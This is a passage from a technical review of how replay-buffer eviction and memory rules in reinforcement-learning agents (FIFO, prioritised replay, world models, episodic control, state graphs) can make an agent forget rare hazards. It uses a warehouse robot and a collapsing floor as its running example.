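Korniak and colleagues help explain why results differ. On 20 simulated humanoid tasks, they compared two ways of making training data more recent: using a smaller FIFO buffer, and sampling recent records more often from a large one. The baseline was uniform sampling from a million records. Cutting the buffer to about 300,000 records improved average performance over training by 4.6%. Keeping the million-record buffer but sampling recent records more often, to the same average recency, improved it by 12.9%. The agent therefore gained more from recent data when it also kept older data.

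The advantage of favouring recent records depends on how much the agent trains for each step it takes. It improved DQN's score on 56 Atari games by 18.9%, but the gain was only 1.2% in a setting where the agent already replayed each record many times.

A robot can keep an old record in its buffer but almost never learn from it. With Korniak and colleagues' setting, the newest record in a full buffer is about a thousand times as likely to enter a batch as the oldest. At eight draws per step, the network trains on a hazard record an average of 0.008 times during the last tenth of the record's time in the buffer, compared with 0.8 times under uniform sampling.

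### Why eviction by surprise removes a learned hazard

Suppose the robot's fall earns a reward of −100 where the network expected −1. The prediction error is −99, so a rule that evicts the least surprising records will keep this one. The error shrinks each time the network trains on the record. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, its size falls below 1 after 44 repetitions. If routine records have errors of around 1, the record of the fall is then less surprising than they are, and the rule becomes more likely to evict it. This happens sooner when the agent samples records by surprise, because it trains on the fall more often.

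A fall that ends the episode is especially easy to learn in this sense. No situation follows it, so the target is always −100. The target for a routine left turn includes the network's own estimate of what comes next, which keeps changing, so some error usually remains.

De Bruin and colleagues made eviction partly random, with a probability that depends on how a record's error ranks in the buffer. At the setting they used in most tests, in a buffer of 10,000 records, the record with the smallest error has about a 21% chance of eviction at each write. If ranks didn't change, that record would last about five writes, and one in the middle of the ranking would last about 130,000.

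If the hazard record were still in the buffer when the network's prediction of danger began to drift, the record's error would rise again and prioritised sampling would select it. De Bruin and colleagues point out that the agent cannot recover a record once the buffer has evicted it.

Eviction by surprise tends to discard experiences of certain hazards and exaggerate hazards that depend on chance. Suppose the floor gives way on one crossing in ten, and the reward is −100 for a fall and 0 for a safe crossing. The correct estimate is then −10. Even after the network learns this estimate, each fall has an error of −90 and each safe crossing an error of +10. The rule therefore keeps the falls and evicts the safe crossings, and the robot comes to overestimate the danger.

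### Whether average return could show the loss

More recent evidence appears to favour keeping FIFO. Korniak and colleagues report that discarding records by estimated value, by advantage (how much better an action was than the agent's average) or by novelty did not improve on FIFO. The evidence is weak because it comes from preliminary experiments for which they give no figures, and they leave a systematic study to future work. They don't mention testing eviction by prediction error, reservoir sampling or a quota for hazards in those experiments.

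Their main measure is also poorly suited to rare states. It averages the agent's return, the total reward in an episode, over evaluations throughout training. If evicting a hazard record leads to one accident in 10,000 episodes, and the accident loses as much reward as ten ordinary episodes earn, the average return falls by 0.1%. In the comparison of samplers with equal recency, the 95% confidence intervals extended up to 1.4% on either side. An accident would have to lose 140 episodes' worth of reward to shift the average by that much.

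The evaluations may not include the accident at all, since a thousand episodes would have a 10% chance of containing one. The researchers also switch off exploration when they evaluate, which keeps the agent on its preferred route and away from many of the states it has forgotten. If FIFO were much worse than the alternatives at retaining hazards, average return would be unlikely to reveal it, though it can show forgetting that affects ordinary episodes, as on the pendulum.

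### Buffers for training language models

Several systems from 2026 use replay to train language models by reinforcement learning. Each record in the buffer is a trajectory, meaning a complete attempt at a task and its reward. The usual methods train on each trajectory once and discard it, which is wasteful when an attempt involves many searches or tool calls. Reusing trajectories is difficult because the model changes quickly, so an old attempt may soon be unlike anything the model would produce.

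Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, give each trajectory the priority

p = (|r| + ε) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where r is the reward, ε a small constant, Δ the number of training steps since the attempt and τ the time scale of the decay. This priority governs both choices: the buffer samples high-priority trajectories more often and, when full, evicts the lowest. The exponential comes from a bound on how much old data is worth. If D measures the divergence between the old and current versions of the model, n old samples are worth at most n × e^(−D) fresh ones. Ma and colleagues then assume that D grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

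On a question-answering task with web-style search, the peak success rate was 0.51 without replay and 0.74 with this buffer. Prioritised replay without the decay reached only 0.34, because old trajectories with large rewards kept dominating the batches. The best decay speed varied between tasks. On a box-pushing puzzle, τ = 500 gave a peak score of 2.30, while τ = 1,500 did no better than no decay.

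The formula uses the size of the reward, so a heavy penalty starts with a high priority. But with τ = 500, a trajectory that earned −1 falls below a fresh one that earned 0.1 after about 1,150 steps. If the designer gives a disastrous attempt a reward of zero, as an ordinary wrong answer might get, its priority is only ε from the start and it is among the first the buffer evicts.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer with separate rules for eviction and sampling. The buffer evicts every attempt more than ten training steps old, whatever its priority. It is more likely to sample attempts whose results differed more from those of other attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight fails, the buffer samples that failure about 2.6 times as often as each success. The method raised the average score of the largest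 model tested, which has four billion weights, from 27.8% to 29.4% on five mathematics benchmarks.

Yoo and colleagues also drop any group of attempts that all earned the same reward, because these groups provide no learning signal under their method. A danger that makes every attempt fail therefore never enters the buffer, and one that makes only a single attempt fail is gone from it within ten steps unless the model fails again.

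LRU and LFU keep items that were used recently or often, whereas *Le Critique* (2026) evicts a trajectory once it has been used in training more than twice. Training stayed stable with higher limits, but new trajectories arrived fast enough to make further reuse unnecessary. However, new trajectories cover only the kinds of attempt the model still makes, so they don't replace evicted examples of dangerous actions it has learned to avoid.

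## World models trained from a limited buffer

Some agents use their buffer to train a network that predicts the environment and then train their policy on its predictions. Evicting a record can therefore change an agent's behaviour by changing the predicted events its policy learns from. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents.

### Training inside the model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which has three networks. The world model compresses each observation into a compact state and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The critic estimates the future reward from a state, and the actor chooses actions. Training repeats four steps:

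1. The agent acts in the real environment and writes the results to its buffer.
2. The world model trains on short sequences drawn from the buffer.
3. Starting from a state in one of those sequences, the actor and the world model generate an imagined trajectory of 16 steps. The actor picks each action and the world model predicts the result.
4. The critic learns to predict the return of these trajectories, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it.

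The return at each imagined step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor, as in DQN. The flag c is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it predicts an end. The weight λ sets how much the return relies on later predictions instead of the critic. If the model predicts the robot's fall, r is −100 and c is 0, so the return is −100. If it predicts a sound floor, r is about −1 and the return includes the reward for completing the delivery.

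Imagined trajectories start only from situations in the buffer. In the earlier DreamerV2, they start from states used to train the world model and run for 15 steps (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*). If the buffer has no records within 15 steps of a place, the actor gets no practice there.

The east corridor is a more dangerous case because junction 4, which leads to it, is still in the buffer, so imagined trajectories can start there and turn east. If the buffer has evicted every record of the corridor, the world model's prediction will drift towards what the buffer records of other corridors, where the floors are sound. The actor can then learn to take the shortcut before the robot goes near it again. DreamerV2 simulates 2,500 trajectories in parallel, so a single wrong prediction can appear in many of them.

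A hazard record that stays in the buffer has little influence. DreamerV2 trains on 50 sequences of 50 steps per batch, so it uses each record in a buffer of a million about once every 400 batches. A large penalty doesn't compensate for this in DreamerV3, because the size of the reward predictor's updates doesn't depend on how large the reward is. A penalty of −100 changes the weights no more than an equally unexpected reward of −1.

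DreamerV2 makes sure that the ends of episodes, which would include most falls, appear often enough. If it chose uniformly among the 50-step sequences in a 500-step episode, the last step would appear in only 0.2% of draws. Its sampling rule raises this to 10%, the same as for a step in the middle.

### When earlier tasks leave the buffer

In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) trained DreamerV2 on several tasks in sequence and varied what its buffer kept. They measured forgetting on each task as the score just after training on it minus the score at the end of the sequence.

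DreamerV2 needed no extra measures against forgetting when trained on three small grid worlds in turn, for 750,000 steps each. Average forgetting was −0.11, meaning that scores on earlier tasks rose slightly, though the standard deviation was 0.30. The experiment barely tested eviction, because the FIFO buffer held two million steps, or eight-ninths of the entire history.

Kessler and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of four harder tasks from Minihack, a set of dungeon games. Each task lasted a million steps, and the buffer held a million steps. By the end of each task, FIFO had evicted all the data from earlier tasks, and the agent partly forgot the early tasks. Reservoir sampling reduced the forgetting most reliably, and they named the resulting agent Continual-Dreamer.

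They also tried a coverage rule like Isele and Cosgun's. It kept relatively few episodes from the second task, a room with traps, because they looked similar to episodes from the first, a plain room. A rule based on resemblance can therefore discard episodes from the more dangerous of two similar places.

Making the buffer larger reduced forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the harder tasks. The agent also forgot when its training time was split unequally between tasks. It trained for 400,000 steps in a room and then 2.4 million on a river crossing, with a buffer of 400,000, and forgot the room under both reservoir sampling and the coverage rule. The room supplied one-seventh of that history, far more than a rare hazard would. Isele and Cosgun had found that coverage helped with a similar imbalance, but here it kept too few of the early episodes.

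Continual-Dreamer can also use an exploration bonus, which rewards the actor for visiting places where several networks' predictions differ. This could be risky after an eviction. If the networks' predictions for the east corridor diverge once its records are gone, the bonus will reward the robot for returning there.

### Splitting the buffer

*ARROW* gives DreamerV3 a FIFO buffer and a reservoir, each holding 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) observations, and draws each training batch from one or the other with equal probability. The comparison agent is an ordinary DreamerV3 with a single FIFO buffer of 2¹⁹ observations.

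Both agents learned six Atari games in sequence and, separately, six visual variants of the platform game CoinRun. Each task lasted about 1.47 million observations, so the single FIFO buffer discarded its last observation from one game about a third of the way through the next.

The scores below are medians over five runs. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an ARROW agent trained on that task alone. Forward transfer compares learning in sequence with learning each task alone, and a negative value means earlier tasks slowed the agent's learning.

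| Tasks | Agent | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | ARROW | 0.115 | −0.190 | 0.553 |
| Atari | DreamerV3 | 2.263 | 0.612 | −0.029 |
| Atari, reversed order | ARROW | 0.264 | −0.092 | 0.811 |
| Atari, reversed order | DreamerV3 | 0.893 | −0.299 | 0.012 |
| CoinRun | ARROW | 0.154 | 0.257 | 0.672 |
| CoinRun | DreamerV3 | 0.416 | 0.503 | 0.847 |
| CoinRun, reversed order | ARROW | −0.062 | 0.449 | 1.121 |
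| CoinRun, reversed order | DreamerV3 | 0.340 | 0.578 | 0.888 |

On Atari, DreamerV3 ended up no better than random play on average, while ARROW kept more than half of its single-task performance. The twentyfold difference in forgetting in the first row overstates ARROW's advantage, because DreamerV3 did unusually well on the game Frostbite while training on it and so had more performance to lose. With the task order reversed, the difference was a little over threefold.

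The split usually slows learning of the current task. By the sixth game, at least 40% of ARROW's training is on the other five. DreamerV3 reached higher peak scores on Frostbite and Seaquest. On CoinRun in the original order, DreamerV3 forgot more but still finished with the higher average score, because the variants are so alike that learning one helps with the others.

On Atari in the original order, forgetting fell from 0.341 to 0.019 when the reservoir's share of the budget rose from a quarter to three-quarters, but forward transfer worsened from −0.087 to −0.470. Across all the tests, however, the differences between these splits were mostly no larger than those between runs.

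A low forgetting score can also mean that an agent had little to forget. An agent without a world model scored 0.192 on Atari because it had barely learned the games.

An earlier version of the system, called WMAR, gave similar results on four Atari games. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024) reports forgetting of 0.071 for WMAR and 0.665 for DreamerV3, and forward transfer of −0.392 for WMAR and 1.049 for DreamerV3. By the end, only 12.5% of WMAR's training samples came from the first game, but it still played that game well. It forgot much of another game, Crazy Climber.

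Like Rolnick and colleagues' smallest reservoir, ARROW's reservoir is still likely to lose a single hazard record. It stores experience in 512 chunks of 512 steps each. The full Atari sequence produces about 17,300 chunks, so a chunk containing the agent's only fall has a 3% chance of being in the reservoir at the end. If that chunk is kept, it will usually include many of the steps leading up to the fall.

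### When old records are wrong

Keeping old experience in the buffer causes a different error when the environment changes. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, using a test with two goals. At first, goal A is worth 4 and goal B is worth 2, and the agent trains from starting points throughout the environment. Then the value of A drops to 1. After that, every training episode starts inside a zone around A that the agent cannot leave, but the researchers still test the agent from starting points outside it.

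To pass, the agent must learn the new value of A while still remembering the way to B. A large FIFO buffer keeps stale records in which A is worth 4. A small one soon discards them, along with everything about B. Reservoir sampling also failed, because it kept stale records of A while new records from the same zone gradually replaced those from other zones.

Their alternative, local forgetting, removes old records only from places the agent is observing again:

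1. The agent first moves at random. From this experience, a network learns to represent each state as a list of numbers, placing states one action apart close together and others further apart.
2. When a new record (s, a, r, s′) arrives, the buffer finds all the stored records whose starting state is within a distance D of s.
3. If there are at least N of these, the buffer evicts the oldest one.
4. The buffer adds the new record.

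Eviction happens when a neighbourhood is full, even if there is plenty of room elsewhere. The total size of the buffer depends on D, N and how much of the environment the agent has visited.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues first tried the rule with a version of Dyna, which updates its value estimates using the predictions of a learned model. In a task where a weak car must climb a hill, only the agent with local forgetting adapted to the change. Its buffer held about 30,000 records, while the best FIFO buffer held all 4.5 million.

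In a small grid world, it was again the only one to adapt lastingly, with about 25,600 records. With the two largest FIFO buffers, the score came close to the best possible after the change and then got worse. The researchers attribute this to the loss of old records, but one of the two buffers had room for every record and evicted nothing. A more likely cause in that case is that records from around A made up a growing share of the training data.

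DreamerV2 and a related agent, PlaNet, train on sequences, so deleting single steps would leave gaps in them. For these agents, the rule removes an old state from the list of possible starting points and erases its reward. The state can stay in the buffer as part of other sequences, but the reward predictor no longer trains on it.

With this change, both agents adapted in a task of reaching for targets with a two-jointed arm. Maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards show both errors. With a large FIFO buffer, it predicted about 2.5 for A, midway between the old and new values. This is more than B's value of 2, so the stale records made the wrong goal look better. With a small FIFO buffer, it predicted A correctly but had completely forgotten B. With local forgetting, it predicted A correctly and remained accurate elsewhere.

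These results cover only changes in reward, in environments that are easy to explore. If a corridor closed or a new one opened, the distances between places would change, and the agent would have to keep updating the network that measures them. The rule also compares each new record with every stored one, which becomes slow in a large buffer.

### A hazard record among safe neighbours

Local forgetting can keep a hazard record in the buffer for as long as the robot avoids the area around the hazard. Deliveries by the long route fill other neighbourhoods, so they don't displace the record of the collapsing floor.

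The buffer is more likely to evict the hazard record if the robot often passes through the same place without harm. Suppose the floor gives way at the corridor entrance, so that the hazard record starts at junction 4, with the action "turn right". Afterwards, the robot turns left at junction 4 on every delivery. The distance test compares only starting states, not actions, so each left turn counts as a newer record of the same place. With N = 10, the value that worked best for the robot arm, the buffer evicts the hazard record after about ten deliveries, whereas the FIFO buffer in the original example kept it for twenty.

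Comparing actions as well as states would solve this problem, but it would not help with a danger that depends on chance. If the floor gives way on one crossing in a thousand and the buffer keeps the last 100 crossings, it will contain no fall about 90% of the time. The rule treats a safe crossing as a correction of the earlier fall, even though both records are true.

If the neighbourhood size D is large enough to include a busy aisle next to the corridor, traffic in the aisle will push out the hazard record. The researchers found that small values of D worked best for adapting to change, and small values also help preserve hazard records.

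Local forgetting has the opposite weakness. After builders repair the floor, only a new record from the corridor can remove the stale warning, and the robot has stopped going there. Stale records can therefore remain indefinitely in places the agent avoids, although the rule corrects them where the agent still goes.

### An accurate model with a policy that forgets

The WMAR paper hypothesised that keeping the world model accurate would help preserve performance on earlier tasks. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) tested this by removing eviction. A DreamerV3 agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, with a buffer that kept every record. To pass, it had to finish with a score of at least 0.6 on every task.

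None of the three runs passed. In each, the agent lost SimpleCrossing, a task in which it has to find a gap in a wall, but kept the other three tasks. Its final scores on SimpleCrossing were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

Nijjer then examined the networks separately and found that it was the actor that had lost the behaviour. The world model still distinguished successful steps in SimpleCrossing from unrewarded ones about as well as it had just after learning the task, with ratios of 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. It also still predicted when episodes would end, and the critic's estimates for old tasks stayed high.

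Nijjer froze the world model and retrained only the actor, using imagined trajectories and no new experience, to check whether the model contained enough information to restore the skill. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. One run reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, another dropped to zero and also worsened performance on a different task, and the third never got above 0.57.

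The other method was imitation, in which the actor generated imagined trajectories, the frozen networks scored them, and the actor learned to copy the actions in the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs, after 2,000 to 7,500 updates. It is still unclear why the usual method fails. Nijjer suggests that the critic may overestimate values, or that noisy updates may interfere with other skills, but tested neither explanation.

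Dream rehearsal applies this imitation throughout training. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent makes 50 imitation updates for each earlier task, starting from that task's stored states. This adds about 15% more computation with four tasks. With dream rehearsal, all three runs passed, and the average score on SimpleCrossing rose from 0.37 to 0.82. Three runs with eight tasks also passed. Copying successful real episodes from the buffer was also enough to pass, but the average on SimpleCrossing was lower, at 0.68.

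The grading itself caused a safety problem. In LavaGap, where touching lava is fatal, nearly all imagined trajectories ended within the 15-step limit, but the original grading formula kept adding predicted value after the imagined death. As a result, between 10% and 38% of the trajectories that the actor learned to copy led into lava, even though the world model had correctly predicted that they would end there.

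Nijjer's correction starts with the probability pₜ that an imagined trajectory gets as far as step t, found by multiplying the predicted chances of continuing at each earlier step. The reward that counts is then

realised reward = Σₜ γᵗpₜrₜ

Any trajectory with an actual reward above 0.3 ranks ahead of every trajectory that only has a high predicted value. Before the correction, the agent met the pass mark on LavaGap in 27%, 19% and 42% of later evaluations in the three runs. After the correction, it met the mark in 95%, 100% and 67%.

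This evidence refutes the assumption that an accurate world model is enough to preserve behaviour, but it comes from three runs per experiment, in small grid worlds, with one order of tasks for each sequence length. The actor doesn't always forget, since this agent kept three of its four tasks without rehearsal and ARROW kept much of its Atari performance.

The warehouse robot could therefore fall again even if it had never evicted the hazard record. DreamerV3 takes whatever action its actor proposes without using its world model to look ahead, so the actor could turn into the corridor even if the world model could correctly predict the fall. PlaNet is less exposed to this failure because it has no separate actor and uses its world model to search for a good sequence of actions before each move. The search takes extra computation, but it lets a correct prediction of the fall change the robot's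 route directly.

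## Episodic control and state graphs

Some agents use their records directly as the world model instead of training a network on them, so evicting a record can change their next decision.

### Storing the best return

The simplest agents of this kind use episodic control, which means repeating whatever worked best before in the same situation. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, gave their agent a table with one entry for each situation s and action a. At the end of an episode, the agent goes back through its steps and updates each entry:

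Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R)

Here R is the return from that step to the end of the episode. If the table has no entry for the pair, the agent stores R. It then chooses the action with the highest entry. The agent can repeat a good run after experiencing it once. It learned faster at first than DQN and other network-based agents on all five Atari games in the study, but some of those agents later overtook it on two of the games.

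An entry's value can only rise. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rule unsuitable where outcomes depend on chance, because the agent would become strongly risk-seeking.

Suppose the floor of the east corridor gives way on one crossing in ten. A delivery through the corridor returns 10 if the floor holds and −100 if it doesn't, an average of −1. The long way round always returns 5, so the robot should take it. The table shows the stored value of the corridor under different update rules.

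| Update rule | After many safe crossings | After a fall | After one more safe crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest return | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the latest return | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| Move halfway to the new return | 10 | −45 | −17.5 |
| Move a tenth of the way | 10 | −1 | 0.1 |

A robot that keeps the highest return goes on using the corridor and loses an average of 6 per delivery. It has no record of the fall, even though nothing was evicted, because the update discards the bad return even when the store is half empty. A larger capacity therefore wouldn't help. The rule is safe only for hazards that are certain. If the floor has gone completely, every crossing returns −100, so the highest return is also −100.

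Blundell and colleagues also tried keeping the latest return, which did worse in preliminary experiments. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, instead moved the stored value part of the way towards each new estimate:

Q ← Q + α(Q_new − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value, as the last two rows of the table show. With α = 0.5, it would take four safe crossings after the fall to raise the corridor's value above 5 again, and with α = 0.1 it would take eight. The robot now prefers the long way, so those crossings would have to come from random exploration.

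Pritzel and colleagues' agent also learned faster than Blundell's. After 10 million frames, its median score across the Atari games was 54.6% of human level, compared with 45.4% for Blundell's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, because the newer agent also learned how to represent each situation.

*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) describes an agent that still follows the older rule, updating an entry only if the new return is higher. The agent uses a language model to enrich its descriptions of states, and it stores only the best action so far for each state. Once the robot has stored a high return for turning left at junction 4, it does not record a fall after turning right.

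### How neighbours fill the gaps

If an episodic controller has no entry for a situation and action, it averages the entries for the most similar situations. Evicting a hazard record therefore leaves the agent with an estimate that may look sound. If the robot loses its record of turning right at junction 4, it averages the values of right turns at other junctions, where the floors held, and gets about 10.

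Neighbours can also outweigh a hazard record that is still in the store. In Blundell and colleagues' 3D mazes, the agent found an exact match less than 0.1% of the time, so nearly every decision relied on a plain average of 50 neighbours. One entry of −100 and 49 entries of 10 average 7.8, which is still higher than the value of the long way round. Pritzel and colleagues instead weight each neighbour by 1/(d² + 0.001), where d is its distance from the current situation. If the hazard record matches exactly and the other 49 are at a distance of 1, the estimate is about −95.

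The two agents also differ in what they evict. Blundell and colleagues describe their rule in one place as removing the least recently updated entry and in another as removing the least recently used. The difference matters for a hazard record. A robot that avoids the corridor never updates the entry for turning right, so under the first rule that entry moves closer to eviction. Under the second rule, the entry stays recent if a lookup counts as use, because the robot looks up and compares all its possible actions each time a delivery takes it through junction 4.

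Pritzel and colleagues' rule does take lookups into account. Their agent keeps up to 500,000 entries for each action and overwrites the one that has gone longest without appearing as a neighbour in a lookup. The robot could avoid the corridor for years and still keep the record of the wrong turn, as long as it kept passing the junction. This would not protect records from further inside the corridor. Neither study tested this, since both measured only scores and learning speed.

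### Forgetting that does no harm

An episodic controller can lose much of its store without losing performance if the nearest remaining entries are good substitutes for the lost ones. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022) tested this in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, using four 20-by-20 grid mazes. The agent started each episode at a random place and looked for a reward of 10, with a penalty of 0.01 for every other step. Its store held the latest return for each action in each state. When the store was full, it evicted the state that had gone longest without an update.

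The study compared two kinds of state description. Structured descriptions gave nearby places similar codes, based on either location or the places an agent would soon reach from there. Unstructured descriptions gave each place an unrelated code, so the closest match to a missing state could be anywhere in the maze.

When memory had room for every state, agents with structured and unstructured descriptions did equally well. Any reduction in capacity hurt the agents with unstructured descriptions, and at 25% of capacity they did little better than a random walk. In most mazes, the agents with structured descriptions performed best when memory had room for only 60–70% of the states. At 25% they did worse than at full capacity, except in the maze with no walls.

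Moderate forgetting helped because it removed old, noisy returns. The agent then favoured similar directions in neighbouring places and took slightly shorter paths to the reward.

This result depended on the eviction rule. When the agent evicted states at random, the benefit disappeared and more forgetting always meant worse performance. Evicting the least recently updated states tended to preserve doorways and places near the reward, which the agent crossed often, and to remove places at the edges. Two differences may explain why, in de Bruin and colleagues' pendulum experiment, a random sample of the past protected a skill that FIFO lost. The maze never changed, and each visit to a doorway renewed its entry, whereas a FIFO buffer evicts the oldest transition no matter how often the agent has repeated it.

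None of the mazes contained a hazard. If the robot avoided a weak floor, that cell would receive few updates and be evicted early, like a place at the edge. The controller would then use the directions stored for the surrounding cells, which might well lead straight across the weak floor. Averaging out isolated exceptions improves the path when they are noise, but it could also remove the record of a rare hazard.

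### Planning on a graph of past states

Episodic control rates single actions, whereas a state graph lets the agent combine parts of different journeys into a route it has never taken as a whole. In the navigation systems here, the graph's nodes are places the agent has seen. Some other systems use graphs to link passages of text that depend on one another.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, built such a graph from an ordinary buffer:

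1. The agent learns to reach nearby goals, with a reward of −1 for every step. The value of a state for a given goal is then minus the number of steps needed to get there, so the value network also predicts distances.
2. Each observation in the buffer becomes a node.
3. The agent adds an edge from one node to another if the predicted distance is below a maximum.
4. To reach a distant goal, it finds the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm and moves from one node on the path to the next.

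In simulated houses, the agent saw only images and reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success of every earlier method fell sharply with distance. For 22 houses the agent had not trained in, the researchers kept the distance network and replaced the graph's nodes with 1,000 random observations from each house. The agent then reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away, compared with under 20% for the same learned policy without a graph.

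This design splits the world model between the store and a network. Evicting an observation removes a possible stopping point, but the network still predicts the distances between the remaining nodes. If it predicts a short distance between two places that are far apart, the search will use this false shortcut, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a "wormhole". They reduced these errors by combining the predictions of several networks.

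### A short route with one bad node

A small example shows how different deletions affect a planner. An agent travels from A to G. The short route, A–B–H–G, takes three steps, but place H has failed once in 100 visits, and that failure added 1,000 steps. A separate safe route takes four steps. The agent uses its records to estimate how many steps each route will take and picks the one with the lower estimate.

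With every record in place, H adds an average of 1,000/100 = 10 steps, so the short route costs 13.

| State of the memory | Estimated cost of short route | Estimated cost of safe route | Route taken | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure recorded | 3 + 10 = 13 | 4 | Safe | 4 |
| Failure record evicted | 3 | 4 | Short | 13 |
| H merged with B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | Short | 13 |
| Node H deleted | No such route | 4 | Safe | 4 |

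After the agent evicts the failure record, its remaining 99 records of H are accurate and all show safe outcomes. It therefore takes the short route, which saves a step on 99 trips out of 100, so its usual experience seems to confirm the choice. On average, however, it loses nine steps per trip compared with the safe route.

Merging preserves every count, but it spreads the failure over more visits. If B has 900 visits, all safe, the merged node has one failure in 1,000 visits, which adds only one step on average. The merged route also has one fewer edge. If the planner kept the original length of three steps, the two routes would tie at four steps.

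Deleting H altogether keeps the agent safe only because its graph no longer has a connection to H, not because it has any information about the danger. If the agent later entered H by chance and nothing went wrong, it would add the node again with no record of past harm.

Even this accidental safety depends on how the agent makes edges. Eysenbach and colleagues' method can connect B directly to G if the distance network predicts that they are two steps apart. The planner would then choose A–B–G, with a total length of three, and the agent would walk through H. It would avoid H only if the distance network had learned the penalty for the failure.

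### When two states can share a node

Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, merge states because large graphs contain too many errors. A graph that keeps every observation has a number of possible edges that grows with the square of the number of nodes, and a single false edge can ruin a plan. Their method merges two states only if they are interchangeable both as starting points and as destinations. Writing d(x, y) for the predicted distance from x to y, this two-way consistency test requires

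max over w of |d(s₁, w) − d(s₂, w)| ≤ τ

max over u of |d(u, s₁) − d(u, s₂)| ≤ τ

The first line compares the distances from the two states to every other state w, and the second compares the distances to them from every other state u. The threshold τ sets how large a difference the test allows. The agent goes through its buffer once and adds a state to the graph only if it isn't interchangeable with one already there.

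Comparing distances in both directions can catch dangers that comparing images alone would miss. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a bottle standing on a table and a bottle about to fall off the edge. The two images are similar, but the agent can't get from the second state back to a safe one, so the distances differ and the states stay separate.

In the route example, whether B and H are merged depends on whether the distances include the failure. If they do, and the failure happens on entering H, then A is one step from B and an average of 12 steps from H, so any threshold below 11 keeps B and H separate. If the network hasn't learned about the failure and the agent can move both ways along each edge, no distance to or from B differs from the matching distance for H by more than one step, so a threshold of 1 would merge them.

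Emmons and colleagues prove a limit on how much merging can lengthen a route. If the shortest path in the full graph has k edges, the matching path in the merged graph is at most 2kτ longer. With distance errors of up to ε, the merged path's length is within kε + 2kτ of the true one. For the three-edge route and τ = 1, the first limit is six extra steps. The guarantee covers only what the distances measure, so if they omit the failure, a path can satisfy the limit and still lead through H.

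Once the graph is built, the agent practises reaching random goals. If it can't get from one node on its path to the next, it deletes the edge between them and plans again. Unlike a merged average, this cleanup would remove the edge into H after one failed move, despite 99 successes. The agent errs towards caution, but only after a failure, and a temporary obstruction would also remove the edge.

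In a maze with thin walls, the combination raised the success rate to 100%, from 28% with Eysenbach and colleagues' full graph and the same amount of cleanup. In SafetyGym, a larger visual environment, it raised the rate from 68.2% to 92.9%.

Emmons and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which states to keep in SafetyGym. Before cleanup, the agent reached 31.2% of goals with random selection and 38.2% with two-way consistency. After a million steps of cleanup, it reached 64.6% and 92.9%. Checking distances in only one direction gave 84.1% or 86.8%, depending on the direction. Most of the improvement came during cleanup, but cleanup was much more effective when the agent had chosen its states well.

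Another weakness of random selection, Emmons and colleagues point out, is that it is as likely to drop a rarely visited bottleneck as any state in a busy area. Their own test is designed to cover the environment regardless of how often the agent visited each part, so it should also help preserve a rare hazard whose distances set it apart. But the SafetyGym success rate measures only whether the agent reached its goal, and Emmons and colleagues say their formulation ignores any damage the agent may cause on the way.

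### Forty-nine rooms and moving objects

A graph can also store facts about a changing world. *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) tests this in the Room Environment, a simulated building with 49 rooms, 18 fixed objects and 18 moving ones. Some inner walls open and close on a schedule. The agent sees only the room it is in. At each of 100 steps, it must say where a named object is and then choose where to go.

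The best agent stored each observation as a fact, such as "desk, at location, gym", with the time it was added, the time it was last used and the number of times the agent had recalled it. These labels let the agent evict facts by FIFO, LRU or LFU, and gave it three ways to choose between conflicting answers and three ways to decide where to explore, making 27 combinations. The rules were fixed, although other work on the Room Environment has trained agents to manage their own memory.

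Kim and colleagues varied the capacity from 0 to 512 records. At 512, the graph agent answered 46.5 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 11.2 for the better of two neural networks that read a FIFO list of past observations. With 16 records or fewer, the networks did better, which the researchers attributed to guesses reinforced by reward. The graph agents did better with 32 records or more.

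These results don't show which eviction rule is best. Kim and colleagues report only the combination with the highest training score at each capacity, so readers can't compare FIFO, LRU and LFU with the other choices held constant. The fourfold gap also may not be due to the form of memory alone. The graph agents explored with a built-in search procedure and visited all 49 rooms, while the networks had to learn exploration and answering together and stopped finding new rooms halfway through or earlier.

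Moving objects had far fewer records in the graph than fixed ones, sometimes only one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the records may have been evicted, that an object may have left a room before the agent arrived, or that its path may rarely have crossed the agent's. Eviction can explain little of the gap at the largest capacity, 512, because the agent receives only 500 to 600 facts in an episode (five or six per step) and so has to evict at most about 90. Most of the missing locations were probably never observed. If so, a better patrol route would help more than a better eviction rule in tracking a moving hazard such as a forklift.

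### How many days to remember

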